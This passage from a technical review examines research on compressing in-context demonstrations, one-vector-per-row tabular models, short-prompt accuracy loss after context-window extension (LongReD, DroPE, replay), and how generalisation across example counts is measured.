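At a threefold reduction, dropping two thirds of the demonstrations scored about the same as ICAE++ and 4 points below MemCom. At an eightfold reduction, the gap between this baseline and MemCom depended heavily on the number of labels. The baseline scored 82.9 and MemCom 83.3 on the task with six labels, but they scored 54.1 and 75.4 on Banking77, which has 77 labels. A budget of 768 tokens holds about 28 Banking77 demonstrations, so the baseline had no example for most labels, while MemCom's compressor received nearly three per label. MemCom's advantage in these tests therefore seems to come largely from covering every label.

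The results are more mixed on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model tested with 3,000-token prompts. On HWU64, which has 64 labels, the baseline beat MemCom by 65.0 to 53.8 at a threefold reduction, and the two were level at sixfold. At eightfold, the baseline fell to the level of random guessing, scoring 16.1 on the six-label task and between 1 and 3 on the other three tasks. But the remaining 384 tokens still hold about 22 demonstrations of the six-label task, and a slightly larger budget gave 60.8. Something other than the missing demonstrations probably went wrong, so the paper's statement that baseline accuracy can fall by over 70 points is weak evidence for compression.

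In preliminary tests on summarisation, question answering and arithmetic, the baseline did about as well as the full set of demonstrations, so compression had no room to improve on the baseline. The paper also doesn't test length generalisation. The researchers trained the compressor on source texts of 5,700 to 6,300 tokens and tested it on about 6,000, and they trained a separate compressor for each budget.

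### Position bias inside compressors

Summary vectors need position numbers too, and compressors that group tokens need a way to choose which ones go together. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Position Bias* that existing methods handle both badly. Their tests use reading passages, mainly for question answering, and do not include prompts made of demonstrations.

One study changed only the position where ICAE's memory tokens start, from a quarter of the way through the input to its end. Scores varied substantially across benchmarks. The study also compared two numberings for 500xCompressor, a related method: one continues the usual count, and the other reassigns the positions. At 16-fold compression, the reassigned numbering raised the share of exactly correct answers from 40.0% to 45.8% with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 30.9% to 32.7% with a 1-billion-parameter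 Llama model. At 32-fold compression, the gains were 1.4 points for Qwen and almost nothing for Llama. A poor choice of position numbers can lower scores by several points even when the summary holds the same amount of information.

The SeCo paper criticises methods such as chunk pooling for merging neighbouring tokens whether or not they are related. Related tokens can end up in different groups, and some groups may contain nothing useful for the query. SeCo instead measures how similar each token's vector is to the query's average vector and uses the most similar tokens as group centres. Each remaining token joins the centre with the highest product of two similarities, token to centre and token to query. SeCo then merges each group with a weighted average.

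SeCo gave exactly correct answers to 53.5% of questions with the Llama model at 16-fold compression, compared with 42.1% for the best competitor. With Qwen3-4B the margin was smaller, 49.7% to 45.8%, and SeCo lost on two of the six datasets. An ablation on six datasets suggests that the advantage comes mainly from using the query. The full method scored 54.2%, while grouping tokens only by their similarity to the centre scored 46.3%. Discarding every token except the centres also scored 46.3%, so merging related tokens helped only when their relevance to the query guided it.

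Because the compressor depends on the query, it has to run again for each one, so an application with a fixed set of demonstrations can't compress them once and reuse the result. Grouping by meaning could also harm demonstrations. In a prompt of labelled reviews, all the "positive" labels resemble each other and might join one group, separated from the reviews they describe. The pairing would then be lost unless the encoder had already copied information about each review into its label. Neighbouring tokens in a demonstration do belong together, so the natural group is one whole demonstration.

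Tang and colleagues also prove that SeCo's merging step ignores the order of the vectors it receives, though they note that this holds only partially with RoPE. The method as a whole can still be sensitive to order, because the encoder computes those vectors from ordered text.

### One vector per row in tabular models

Demonstrations from a table are easy to compress separately because each is a row with the same columns. TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, does this in three steps.

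1. For each column, 128 learned vectors attend to all the labelled rows' values in that column, and then every value in the column attends to those 128 vectors. This tells the network where a value lies in the column's distribution.
2. A small transformer processes the values in each row together with four extra tokens. The final states of the four tokens, joined end to end, give one vector of 512 numbers for the row.
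3. The network adds the label to each labelled row's vector. A 12-layer transformer then attends over these vectors, and unlabelled rows attend only to labelled ones.

TabICL compresses a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, or a million values, into 10,000 vectors. It combines both kinds of compression, since the number of column vectors is fixed at 128 while the number of row vectors grows with the number of examples. RoPE applies only across the columns of a row, so adding rows does not require extrapolating to new positions. The last transformer has no causal mask between labelled rows.

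Qu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of column positions using a dataset whose four columns have the same distribution over five possible values. Without positions, the network identifies columns only by their distributions, so rows with the same values in a different order collapse to the same vector. RoPE kept these rows distinct. RoPE also makes the prediction depend on column order, which the team reduces by averaging over 32 variants with shuffled columns and classes.

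On datasets of up to 150,000 rows, TabICL's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of TabPFNv2, which keeps a separate vector for every value in the table. On datasets with more than 10,000 rows, TabICL did better than both TabPFNv2 and CatBoost, a decision-tree method. That comparison favours TabICL somewhat, because TabPFNv2 had trained on tables with at most 2,048 labelled rows and memory limits forced the team to cut its test tables to 30,000 rows. The overall result suggests that using one vector per row loses little accuracy on smaller tables, though the two models also differ in their training data.

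The largest test tables had about 100,000 labelled rows, less than twice the 60,000 in TabICL's longest training tables and far fewer than the 500,000 it can process. The paper plots each method's rank against the number of rows. A method's rank also depends on how well its competitors do, so the plot does not show how much accuracy more rows add.

*TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger model with a similar design. It has 409 million parameters, 256 summary vectors per column and a vector of 1,024 numbers per row. With 16,384 rows, full attention within a column needs 268 million scores per head, while reading into the summary vectors and back needs 8.4 million. TabFM also adds the labels to the individual values before compressing each row, so that the row vector can reflect which columns predict the label. RoPE again applies only across columns.

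Kong and colleagues trained TabFM on tables of 2,048 rows at first and 16,384 at the end. On the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark, it ranked first among models that need no tuning and beat TabICLv2 in 80% of head-to-head comparisons. For larger tables, they rely on length generalisation or use a subset of the rows. They do not break accuracy down by row count, so the results show that a model with compressed rows can be very accurate, but not how it behaves at small or unfamiliar row counts.

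A simple row compressor may be enough. *TABSWIFT* (Liu and Ye, 2026) pads each row to a fixed width, or reduces it with a standard statistical method if it is too wide, then turns it into one vector with a single learned linear map. The model is competitive with TabPFNv2 and TabICL and runs faster.

The fewer-demonstrations baseline is also strong for tables. In *Closing the Context Gap*, Zeldes (2026) gave TabFM and TabPFN-3, the latest version of TabPFN, between 10% and 50% of the labelled rows of 38 classification datasets. Using all the rows was better in 185 of 190 comparisons for TabPFN-3 and 188 of 190 for TabFM, where each comparison is one dataset at one fraction. Yet both models, with at most half the rows, had a better average rank than XGBoost with all of them.

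Zeldes then recovered part of the lost accuracy with a linear correction to the network's last layer. For each dataset, the method passes 1,000 artificial unlabelled rows through the model twice, once with all the labelled rows as context and once with the subset. It then fits a matrix that maps the internal vectors from the second pass towards those from the first. With 10% of the rows, the correction closed a median of 48% of the gap for TabPFN-3 and 45% for TabFM, about as much as doubling the number of rows. The matrix is in effect a fixed-size summary of the rows that the model no longer receives. On five of the 38 datasets, the correction made both models slightly worse on average.

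### Does compression remove noise?

Some researchers argue that compression can improve accuracy as well as save computation, because averaging several vectors cancels their random differences and keeps what they share. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation for the results of their method, HiLS, in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*. HiLS divides the prompt into chunks of 64 tokens and gives each chunk a learned summary key. Each token uses these keys to choose 32 chunks, then attends to the original tokens in them.

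Hu and colleagues trained models with 345 million parameters on 8,000-token sequences and tested them at the same length. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, HiLS scored 72%, compared with 34% to 39% for versions of full attention. They suggest that in full attention many irrelevant tokens each receive a little weight, and that compressed keys give a cleaner signal.

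The other results do not fit well with the explanation that averaging removes noise, because the plainest average should then help most. Three existing methods that summarise each chunk by the mean of its keys scored only 16% to 34% on the same task. On the easier task of finding one planted item, they scored 49% to 92%, while full attention and HiLS both scored 100%. Unlike those methods, HiLS improves its summaries directly through the training loss, which is at least as likely as noise removal to be the cause of its advantage.

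Averaging the keys in a chunk can hide a single important token, because the score of an averaged key is the average of the individual scores. Suppose one token in chunk A scores 8 and the other 63 score 0, while all 64 tokens in chunk B score 0.5. The averaged key for A scores 0.125 and the one for B scores 0.5, so B ranks higher even though A contains the highest-scoring token.

| | Chunk A | Chunk B |
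|---|---|---|
| Score of the averaged key | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Log of the summed exponentials, as in full attention | 8.02 | 4.66 |

Full attention would give chunk A about 29 times as much weight as chunk B, but ranking chunks by their averaged keys would put B first. HiLS avoids this by weighting the keys within each chunk unequally and adding a correction for how evenly the weights are spread.

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how much information is lost by averaging demonstrations. Suppose a compressor averages them in groups of five, so that each vector holds the mean of five inputs and the mean of their five answers. The mean answer still follows the hidden rule, and its noise has a fifth of the original variance. But the inputs point in random directions, so their mean also has a fifth of the original variance. Multiplying both means by √5 gives a pair with exactly the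 same distribution as one ordinary demonstration. Averaging 200 noisy demonstrations into 40 vectors is therefore no better than keeping 40 and deleting the rest. With 20-dimensional inputs and noise variance σ², least squares has an expected error of 2.05σ² in either case, compared with 1.11σ² for all 200.

Averaging the products xᵢxᵢᵀ and xᵢyᵢ instead would lose nothing. Whether compression beats using fewer demonstrations therefore depends on what the compressor computes before averaging. A learned compressor can in principle find the right quantities for a task, and MemCom's scores on tasks with many labels suggest that training on web text partly achieves this.

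Compression itself seems to have helped in one case. On Banking77, Gemma2-2B scored 41.7 with all 3,000 tokens of demonstrations and 47.6 with MemCom's 512 vectors. But it scored 38.1 with 1,024 vectors and 42.4 with 384, so the benefit did not rise or fall steadily with the number of vectors. None of the study's other tasks showed a benefit. Gemma may handle long prompts for this task poorly, in which case a shorter input would help even if the compressor removed no noise.

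Compression is riskiest when the query depends on one demonstration and the compressor runs before the query is available. EVALM and MemCom both work this way, so they have to keep whatever a later query might need. If a summary vector averages 50 demonstrations and only one of them belongs to a rare class, that one contributes 2% of the vector. Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of loss with MemCom, which did worse than the uncompressed prompt at translating from languages with little training data. That task requires the model to match particular words to their English equivalents.

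Tabular models lower this risk by giving each row its own vector, so attention can still find a rare case. However, the example count stays as high as before, so attention is still spread thinly. HiLS keeps the original tokens and uses its summaries only to choose which ones to read. A poor summary can therefore make the model miss a demonstration on one query, but the demonstration remains available for the next.

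## Accuracy lost on short prompts

A change that helps a model on long prompts can cost it accuracy on short ones. The size of this short-context loss depends on the comparison, and published comparisons use three different baselines:

- The same architecture without the design, trained in the same way. The difference is the cost of the design itself.
- The same model before its developers extended its context. The difference is what a user gives up by switching to the long-context version.
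- A model with the same amount of training, all of it on short prompts. The difference is the cost of training on long prompts, whatever the design.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, extended the context window of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B from 8,192 to 32,000 tokens. The original model scored 55.16 on a set of short benchmarks. The extended model scored 51.00 without their training method and 54.85 with it, so the method recovered 3.85 of the 4.16 points lost and left a loss of 0.31. They did not test a model that received the same extra training on short text only, which might have scored above the original and made the loss larger.

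### The cost of extending a trained model

Developers usually extend a context window by rescaling RoPE's angles and then training further on long text. Dong and colleagues did this with 1 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards. They tested the model on 17 short-prompt benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding, mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense, and averaged the scores for the five areas with equal weight.

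Enlarging the RoPE base for a 32,000-token window lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 55.2 to 51.0, and using position interpolation lowered it to 49.4. With a 128,000-token window, the model scored 50.1. Extending Mistral-7B's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered its score from 51.1 to 40.7.

In the first Llama run, more than half of the drop in the average came from coding, where the score fell from 41.2 to 29.3. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the score fell from 34.8 to 14.0. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell by only 2.8 points, and the score on one reading benchmark rose slightly.

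These figures come from light training. Dong and colleagues note that other teams trained on more than 100 billion tokens during extension and found some short-text abilities unaffected or improved.

### Drift and forgetting

Dong and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. The first is drift, meaning that the extended model's internal vectors no longer match those of the original on the same text. They measured it on 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Raising Llama-3's RoPE base from 500,000 to 100 million reduced the similarity to 0.83, and training on long text then raised it only to 0.94.

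Models that stayed closer to the original also kept more of their MMLU accuracy. In one series with the same amount of training and a 32,000-token window, a base of 5 million gave a similarity of 0.943 and an MMLU score of 62.2, while a base of 5 × 10²⁰ gave 0.856 and 56.5. This correlation does not show that drift from the original causes the loss, because the larger base could lower similarity and accuracy independently.

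*Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence because its experiment involved no training. It applied YaRN with a factor of 8 to Llama-2-7B and left the weights unchanged. Accuracy still fell on five short common-sense and question-answering tasks, and forgetting cannot explain the drop. The largest drop was from 67.7 to 58.6 on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 73.5 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible sentence endings, and by 3.6 to 4.5 points on the other three tasks. Changing the rotations is therefore enough to cause a loss. Methods that set the factor from the prompt length, such as Dynamic YaRN, avoid this loss because they leave the rotations unchanged on prompts that fit the original window.

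The second cause is forgetting. Dong and colleagues tested checkpoints of Llama-3-8B during training on 32,000-token text. Scores on four benchmarks with short prompts recovered over roughly the first 32 steps, then gradually declined. The early recovery fits the idea that training repairs the damage from the new rotations. The rotations stayed the same throughout, so continued training on long text must have caused the later decline.

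### Replaying short text

A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes short text back into the training data. Dong and colleagues replaced half of the long text with 8,192-token text and kept the total at 1 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Original | Long text only | Half short text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.8 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.0 | 74.1 | 78.2 |
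| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 75.4 | 70.7 | 72.8 |

Replay helped on all four but restored only PIQA fully. A different mixture, with three eighths of the tokens in 1,024-token texts and one eighth in 8,192-token texts, did worse than long text alone. The average fell to 45.9, mainly because scores on two reading benchmarks collapsed, from 66.6 to 0.9 on SQuAD v2 and from 50.5 to 0.2 on DROP. Scores on two other reading benchmarks held steady or improved, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. Mistral-7B's scores did not collapse with the same kind of mixture.

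Other teams report smaller effects. In early experiments for *Olmo 3* that used 10 billion tokens, a mixture with 66% long text lowered scores on short benchmarks by 2.5 points, and one with 34% long text lowered them by 0.8. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with a 32,000-token window while keeping half of the data below 4,096 tokens.

Replaying short data can also reduce the benefit of extending the context. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) studies models that read both images and text. Training on long data alone lowered the average score on short benchmarks only from 66.47 to 65.48. Making 20% of the data short raised that average to 66.53 but lowered accuracy on questions about long documents from 57.70 to 55.57, so the team decided to use no short data.

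### Matching the original model

LongReD uses the original model as a teacher for the extended one. At each step it combines three kinds of training:

1. The extended model predicts the next token on long text, as usual.
2. Both models read the same 1,024-token text. The extended model learns to reproduce the teacher's internal vectors at three or six selected layers. These include the last layer and the layers where the two models' attention differs most.
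3. Both models read the same text, as long as the original window. The teacher numbers the tokens normally, while the extended model skips indices so that the last token has the highest index of the new window. The extended model learns to reproduce the teacher's final vectors.

The third kind of training splits a text into a beginning, a middle and an end. With an 8,192-token text and a 32,000-token target, the beginning keeps its usual position indices, the end's indices finish at 31,999, and the middle gets indices at a random place between them. This trains the model on large distances between tokens, using text still short enough for the teacher to handle.

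The table gives the average on short benchmarks. The mixed-length column uses the same data as LongReD, but without a teacher.

| Model, new window and RoPE change | Original | Long text only | Mixed lengths | LongReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32,000, larger base | 55.2 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, 32,000, interpolation | 55.2 | 49.4 | 45.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128,000, larger base | 55.2 | 50.1 | 43.3 | 54.0 |
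| Mistral-7B, 128,000, larger base | 51.1 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 46.3 |

LongReD recovers most of the loss for Llama but little more than half for Mistral. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks in long prompts, LongReD scored higher than training on long text alone with the 32,000-token Llama (85.0 against 82.8) but lower at 128,000 tokens (64.9 against 69.7). Drawing the middle indices uniformly, instead of favouring the centre of the window, raised the 128,000-token score to 68.4.

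Either form of distillation alone gives nearly the full method's scores on the short benchmarks. The 32,000-token Llama averaged about 54.3 without the second kind of training and 54.6 without the third, compared with 54.9 for the full method. The texts used in the second kind also have to be short. When Dong and colleagues lengthened them from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, scores on the short benchmarks hardly changed, but the RULER score fell from 85.0 to 75.5. They found that the position information in the model's internal vectors changes abruptly at the edge of the old window.

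Two simpler methods recover about two thirds of the loss. Averaging the extended model's weights with the original's gave a short-prompt average of 53.5. Training only the attention layers gave 53.8 and the best RULER score in that comparison, 85.9. The second method leaves the MLP layers unchanged, and Dong and colleagues say the model stores knowledge in those layers.

According to Li, LongRoPE2 avoids drift by training with the original RoPE on short samples and the rescaled version on long ones, so the model never reads short text with unfamiliar rotations. The disadvantage is that when a conversation grows past the length at which the model switches versions, the model has to process the earlier text again, because its stored keys have the old rotations.

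### Removing the position code after training

Panwar and colleagues found that leaving out the positional encoding barely changed the error of regression networks within the training range. Language models lose more accuracy without it. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 494 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity at that length was 21.72 with RoPE and 23.77 with no positional encoding (NoPE).

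One explanation for the gap is that transformers without a position code learn slowly. Before training, all token vectors are small random vectors that lie close together. Without a position code, an attention head therefore gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token, and the gradients that would teach it a preference, such as for the previous token, are close to zero. RoPE rotates each key by a different angle, so scores differ even between identical tokens. Measured gradients towards two common attention patterns were larger with RoPE in every layer, and the difference grew with depth.

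This account implies that a model needs the positional encoding mainly while it is learning. DroPE uses RoPE for most of the training, removes it from every layer, and then continues training at the original context length. This last phase, called recalibration, needs no long text.

| Step at which they removed RoPE, out of 16,000 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (NoPE throughout) | 23.77 |
| 8,000 | 22.42 |
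| 14,000 | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

Every model in the table had the same total training, so the comparison between models of the same architecture is fair. Removing the positional encoding after 14,000 steps barely reduced performance at the training length, and at twice that length the model retrieved planted items more accurately than the NoPE, ALiBi and YaRN models did.

Gelberg and colleagues also applied DroPE to models that had already been trained. SmolLM-360M had trained on 600 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. They recalibrated it on another 30, 60 or 120 billion tokens, which is 5% to 20% of the original amount, and it regained over 95% of its original performance within the first 5 billion. For SmolLM-1.7B and Llama2-7B they used 20 billion tokens, which is 2% and 0.5% of the original training respectively. This is far more than the 1 billion tokens in LongReD, but tokens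 in short sequences need less computation.

On six short multiple-choice benchmarks, the average score with DroPE rose from 53.1 to 53.4 for SmolLM-360M and from 60.3 to 60.6 for SmolLM-1.7B. Changes on individual benchmarks ranged from −1.4 to +1.8 points. But the original models did not receive the extra training, and further training with RoPE might have improved them too. The 494-million-parameter experiment is better evidence that DroPE causes little loss of accuracy on short prompts, because extra training does not confound its comparison.

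Results on MultiFieldQA, a benchmark of questions about long documents, hint at a small loss of accuracy on its shortest prompts. The table compares SmolLM with DroPE against SmolLM with YaRN and with NTK scaling (the change-of-base method).

| Prompt length (tokens) | DroPE | NTK | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4,000 | 32.82 | 34.25 | 33.96 |
| 4,000–8,000 | 24.73 | 22.30 | 22.91 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 30.07 | 21.63 | 20.08 |

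DroPE trails the NTK- and YaRN-rescaled models by 1.1 to 1.4 points in the first row and leads them by 8 to 10 in the last. The first row includes prompts up to twice the training length of 2,048 tokens, so it is not purely a short-prompt test. It also omits the original SmolLM, but Gelberg and colleagues set the strength of the NTK and YaRN rescaling according to length, so both models should behave much like the original on prompts within the training window. A gap of about one point is weak evidence anyway, since DroPE's own score falls by 8 points between one pair of neighbouring rows and rises by 5 between another.

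DroPE sharpens attention on long prompts by multiplying the attention scores, for SmolLM by 1 + 0.103 log s, where s is the prompt length divided by the training length. At the training length the multiplier is 1, so the scores are unchanged. DroPE's advantage over YaRN on long prompts depends on the tasks. On a needle test and four selected tasks, DroPE averaged 30.5 and YaRN 19.9, but over the whole LongBench suite the averages were 13.8 and 13.1.

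### The cost of longer training windows

A model can lose accuracy on short text even when its positional encoding is unchanged. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch, using windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Each model received 10 billion tokens from long books and the same number of updates, and the study compared models trained on longer windows with models trained on shorter ones.

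They then tested the models on short texts and questions, without demonstrations. Accuracy on language-understanding tasks and on questions answered from memory was highest after training with context windows of about 2,048 tokens. Next-word prediction was best at about 8,192. Windows longer than these made results worse on all three, and the pattern was the same for every model size.

To check whether RoPE was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment at 259 million parameters with ALiBi and with LongRoPE, which gives each pair of entries its own rescaling factor. They trained the LongRoPE models by continuing from the 512-token RoPE model at each longer window. With all three encodings, scores peaked at an intermediate window and then declined. ALiBi scored somewhat lower overall, so the choice of encoding still matters, but part of the accuracy lost on short prompts seems to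 come from the training length itself.

A control experiment shows that sequence length alone does not cause the gain or the decline. The researchers built long windows by joining shuffled 512-token pieces from different documents, and performance stayed almost flat as the window grew. Both effects appear only when the model finds useful information in distant text.

Their explanation is that a model trained with useful text in its window stores less of that information in its weights, so it does worse when the text is missing. They support this with a fine-tuning experiment on questions from four professional fields. Each training question came with eight passages, with none, half or all of them about the question's own field. After training with all eight relevant, Qwen3-14B answered 58.4% of new questions correctly without passages, compared with 64.7% after training with irrelevant ones.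 It did better when the passages supported the right answer and much worse when they supported a wrong one.

The researchers also prove that a longer window can lower but never raise the minimum amount of task information that the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy. The proof does not show that ordinary training approaches this minimum. The pretraining experiments were small by current standards and made four passes over the same 2.5 billion tokens, so the best window may be different in larger models.

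Released models show a similar loss, though its cause is less clear. The long-context version was significantly worse than the short-context version in 20 of 23 comparisons across two open model families, Phi-3 (128,000 against 4,000 tokens) and Olmo 3 (65,000 against 8,000). The two versions also differ in their later training, and Phi-3's long version uses rescaled rotations, so drift and forgetting could explain the results as well.

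### Where researchers found a loss

The findings fall into three groups, and the baseline often decides which group a design belongs to.

| Design | Baseline | Result on short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **No loss seen** | | |
| No position code, in-context regression | Same architecture | Error barely changes |
| DroPE, 494 million parameters | Same architecture | Perplexity 21.73 against 21.72 |
| DroPE, two SmolLM models | Before removal | Averages 0.3 and 0.4 points higher |
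| Structured Prompting with one group | Before the change | Identical to the ordinary model |
| **Loss seen** | | |
| No position code, language model | Same architecture | Perplexity 23.77 against 21.72 |
| YaRN without training | Before extension | 3.6 to 9.1 points lower, depending on the task |
| Training on long text | Before extension | 4.2 to 10.4 points lower |
| LongReD | Before extension | 0.3 to 4.8 points lower |
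| SAICL, 16 demonstrations | Same architecture | 4.2 points lower |
| Training window above the best length | Shorter training window | Accuracy declines as the window grows |
| **Short prompts not reported** | | |
| DroPE, Llama2-7B | – | Only long-document tasks |
| MemCom | – | Only prompts of about 3,000 or 6,000 tokens |
| TabFM | – | No breakdown by number of rows |

Similar training loss can also support placing a method in the "no loss" group, but less strongly. *Beyond Real* (2025) introduces RoPE++, a RoPE variant whose pretraining loss curves almost overlap with those of plain RoPE. Average loss can still hide failures on particular prompts, as with ALiBi and FIRE, which had high errors on prompts of repeated examples in the regression tests of Lin and colleagues.

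### What this means for demonstrations

Most of this evidence concerns documents or single questions, but 12 of the 17 short benchmarks that Dong and colleagues tested had prompts with 1 to 25 demonstrations. After Llama-3-8B was extended to 32,000 tokens with long text alone, scores on these twelve fell by an average of 2.4 points. Scores on the other five fell by an average of 6.5 points, or 2.9 without HumanEval. A few demonstrations therefore did not prevent the loss or make it much worse, though the two groups contain different tasks.

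The comparison of Phi-3 and Olmo 3 used the same benchmarks with and without demonstrations. Without them, the long-context version was significantly worse in all 11 comparisons tested. With demonstrations, which numbered 2 to 10 on most tasks, it was significantly worse in 9 of 12. Demonstrations may make up for some of the information that the weights lack. They may also simply show the model how to format its answer, which matters because the test extracted an option letter from generated text.

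None of these studies varied only the number of demonstrations, so they cannot show whether the loss shrinks or grows as a prompt gains examples. Results for prompt length may not carry over to example count. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed many separate items in one prompt, and performance fell as items were added. Padding each item with irrelevant text, from about 136 to 326 tokens on average, hardly affected performance, so length alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The items were tasks to complete, not examples to learn from, so the comparison with demonstrations is indirect.

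The regression work shows a loss caused by example count itself. A one-step averaging rule tuned for 40 demonstrations does worse with ten than always predicting zero. The rule involves no positional encoding, so neither replaying short documents nor restoring the original rotations would fix the loss. Training on varied example counts would address it more directly.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* includes the only experiment here that varies the number of demonstrations in training and measures how much the trained model depends on them. The researchers trained small transformers, with up to 7.5 million parameters, on four kinds of task: operations on strings of bits, rearranging letters, digit arithmetic and a simple cipher. Each prompt contained some number of demonstrations and one query. They then tested the models with correct demonstrations and with demonstrations that consistently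 followed a wrong rule.

On the bit and letter tasks, the gap between the two tests widened as the number of training demonstrations grew, and accuracy with wrong demonstrations approached random guessing. The bit-operation result held when every network saw the same 128 test demonstrations. The gap did not change on digit arithmetic, and on the cipher it changed only at the largest count. Training on more demonstrations can therefore make a network rely on them when it might otherwise have learned the rule, but this depends on the task.

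In-context regression requires that reliance, because every prompt has a new rule that the weights cannot store. It becomes a disadvantage when the rule is the same in every prompt and the user supplies few demonstrations or none. The experiment does not measure that disadvantage directly. The researchers left out a test without demonstrations because the networks had never seen such a prompt in training.

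EVALM gives a rough idea of the size of this loss in a language model. Fine-tuning it on prompts with many examples lowered its accuracy without demonstrations by 1.8 points and raised its best accuracy by 2.4 points.

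## Measuring generalisation in length and example count

Fine-tuning helped EVALM at some example counts but not at others, and the same is true of most designs for long prompts. Changing any one of the measure, the example counts tested, the number of training runs or the reference predictor can reverse a conclusion.

### Six measures

Suppose a model is trained on prompts with up to N demonstrations, and let E(n) be its average squared error on prompts with n demonstrations. Researchers use six main measures of generalisation.

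| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Error curve | E(n) at every tested n |
| Error divided by d | E(n) / d, where d is the number of entries in x |
| Excess error | E(n) minus the error of a reference predictor, such as least squares or ridge regression |
| Accuracy beyond the training count | Mean accuracy over the tested counts above N |
| Extrapolation ratio | Longest test length that passes a threshold, divided by the longest training length |
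| Exponent | The γ in E(n) ∝ n^(−γ), estimated from two counts as log(E(n₁)/E(n₂)) / log(n₂/n₁) |

Dividing the squared error by d makes regression tasks of different sizes comparable. With Gaussian inputs and rules, the answers have variance d, so always answering zero gives an average score of 1 for any d. Garg and colleagues plot this normalised error, averaging 1,280 prompts for each point. They compute 90% confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap trials, each of which resamples the results with replacement and recomputes the average. These intervals reflect variation between test prompts, but measuring variation between training runs requires training several networks.

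When the answers are noisy, even a predictor that knew the hidden rule w would have an error of σ², the variance of the noise, so it is useful to measure excess error, the amount above σ². *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can reach an excess error of order dσ²/n, up to logarithmic factors, in linear regression with n examples and d dimensions. No method can achieve a faster rate on this problem.

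That rate corresponds to an exponent of 1 for the excess error only. With d = 20, the excess error of least squares falls from 0.112σ² at 200 demonstrations to 0.053σ² at 400, an exponent of 1.08. The total error, which includes the noise floor of σ², falls from 1.112σ² to 1.053σ², an exponent of 0.08. A reported exponent therefore means little unless the paper also states whether the floor was subtracted and which demonstration counts were used.

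Mehta and Gupta (2025), in *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning*, measured exponents of 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for sparse linear rules and 0.43 for decision trees, each over three training runs. They do not list the example counts used in the fit. Their theory does not explain the 0.98 exponent, because its upper bound on the error has an exponent of at most one half.

### How the ranking flips

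The average rule and the sum rule for in-context regression, both tuned for 40 demonstrations, show how much the choice of count matters.

| Demonstrations | Average rule | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.755 |
| 40 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| 200 | 0.164 | 6.32 |
| Mean of the three | 0.51 | 2.47 |

The ranking of the average and sum rules reverses between 10 and 200 demonstrations. The average rule is well ahead on the mean, so a user with ten demonstrations who relied on the mean would pick the wrong rule. When the 200-demonstration prompts are excluded, the sum rule leads by 0.55 to 0.68. Neither mean shows that the curves cross. The usual training objective is also a mean of this kind. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) averages squared error over all context lengths.

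The extrapolation ratio depends on the error threshold for passing. With a threshold of 0.35, the sum rule passes up to 61 demonstrations, for a ratio of 1.5. The ratio rises to 1.9 with a threshold of 0.5, and to 2.5 with a threshold of 1, which is the error from always answering zero. The average rule passes all three thresholds at every count tested from 40 upwards, so its ratio is the longest test divided by 40, which is a lower bound. This ratio also doesn't show that the average rule fails at ten demonstrations.

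### Reference predictors and training counts

With noisy answers, least squares is a poor reference near its error peak. With d = 20 and 22 demonstrations, for example, its expected error is 21σ². Ridge regression with the right penalty is a better reference when the rules are Gaussian, because no model can have a lower expected error. With exact answers, least squares has zero error from 20 demonstrations onwards, so the ratio of a model's error to the least-squares error is undefined and only the difference is usable.

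The right reference also depends on how many rules the training prompts contained. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* compares two ideal predictors. If training draws from a fixed list of M rules, the best predictor on those prompts averages over them, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations. Ridge regression is the best predictor when the number of rules is unlimited. A network that has memorised the list can therefore beat ridge regression on the training rules and still fail on a new one, so the test has to use new rules.

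No formula gives the best possible error on real text, but a model fine-tuned on the same examples can serve as a reference. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) made this comparison on five classification datasets. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better when there were few of them, but with several thousand, fine-tuning overtook it on some datasets. In-context accuracy can therefore rise with more examples and still be lower than fine-tuning on them would achieve.

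Researchers also differ in how they choose the training counts. Some train at a single count or over a range and test beyond it, which measures example-count generalisation. Others train a separate network for each count and test it at the same count, as in the main comparison of SAICL with full attention. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the part of the error that longer test prompts cannot remove shrinks as the training count rises. The error therefore keeps falling when both counts grow together, even though each network's error would level off on longer prompts. At 200 demonstrations, the one-step rule has an error of 0.095 if it is tuned for 200, but 0.164 if it is the average rule tuned for 40.

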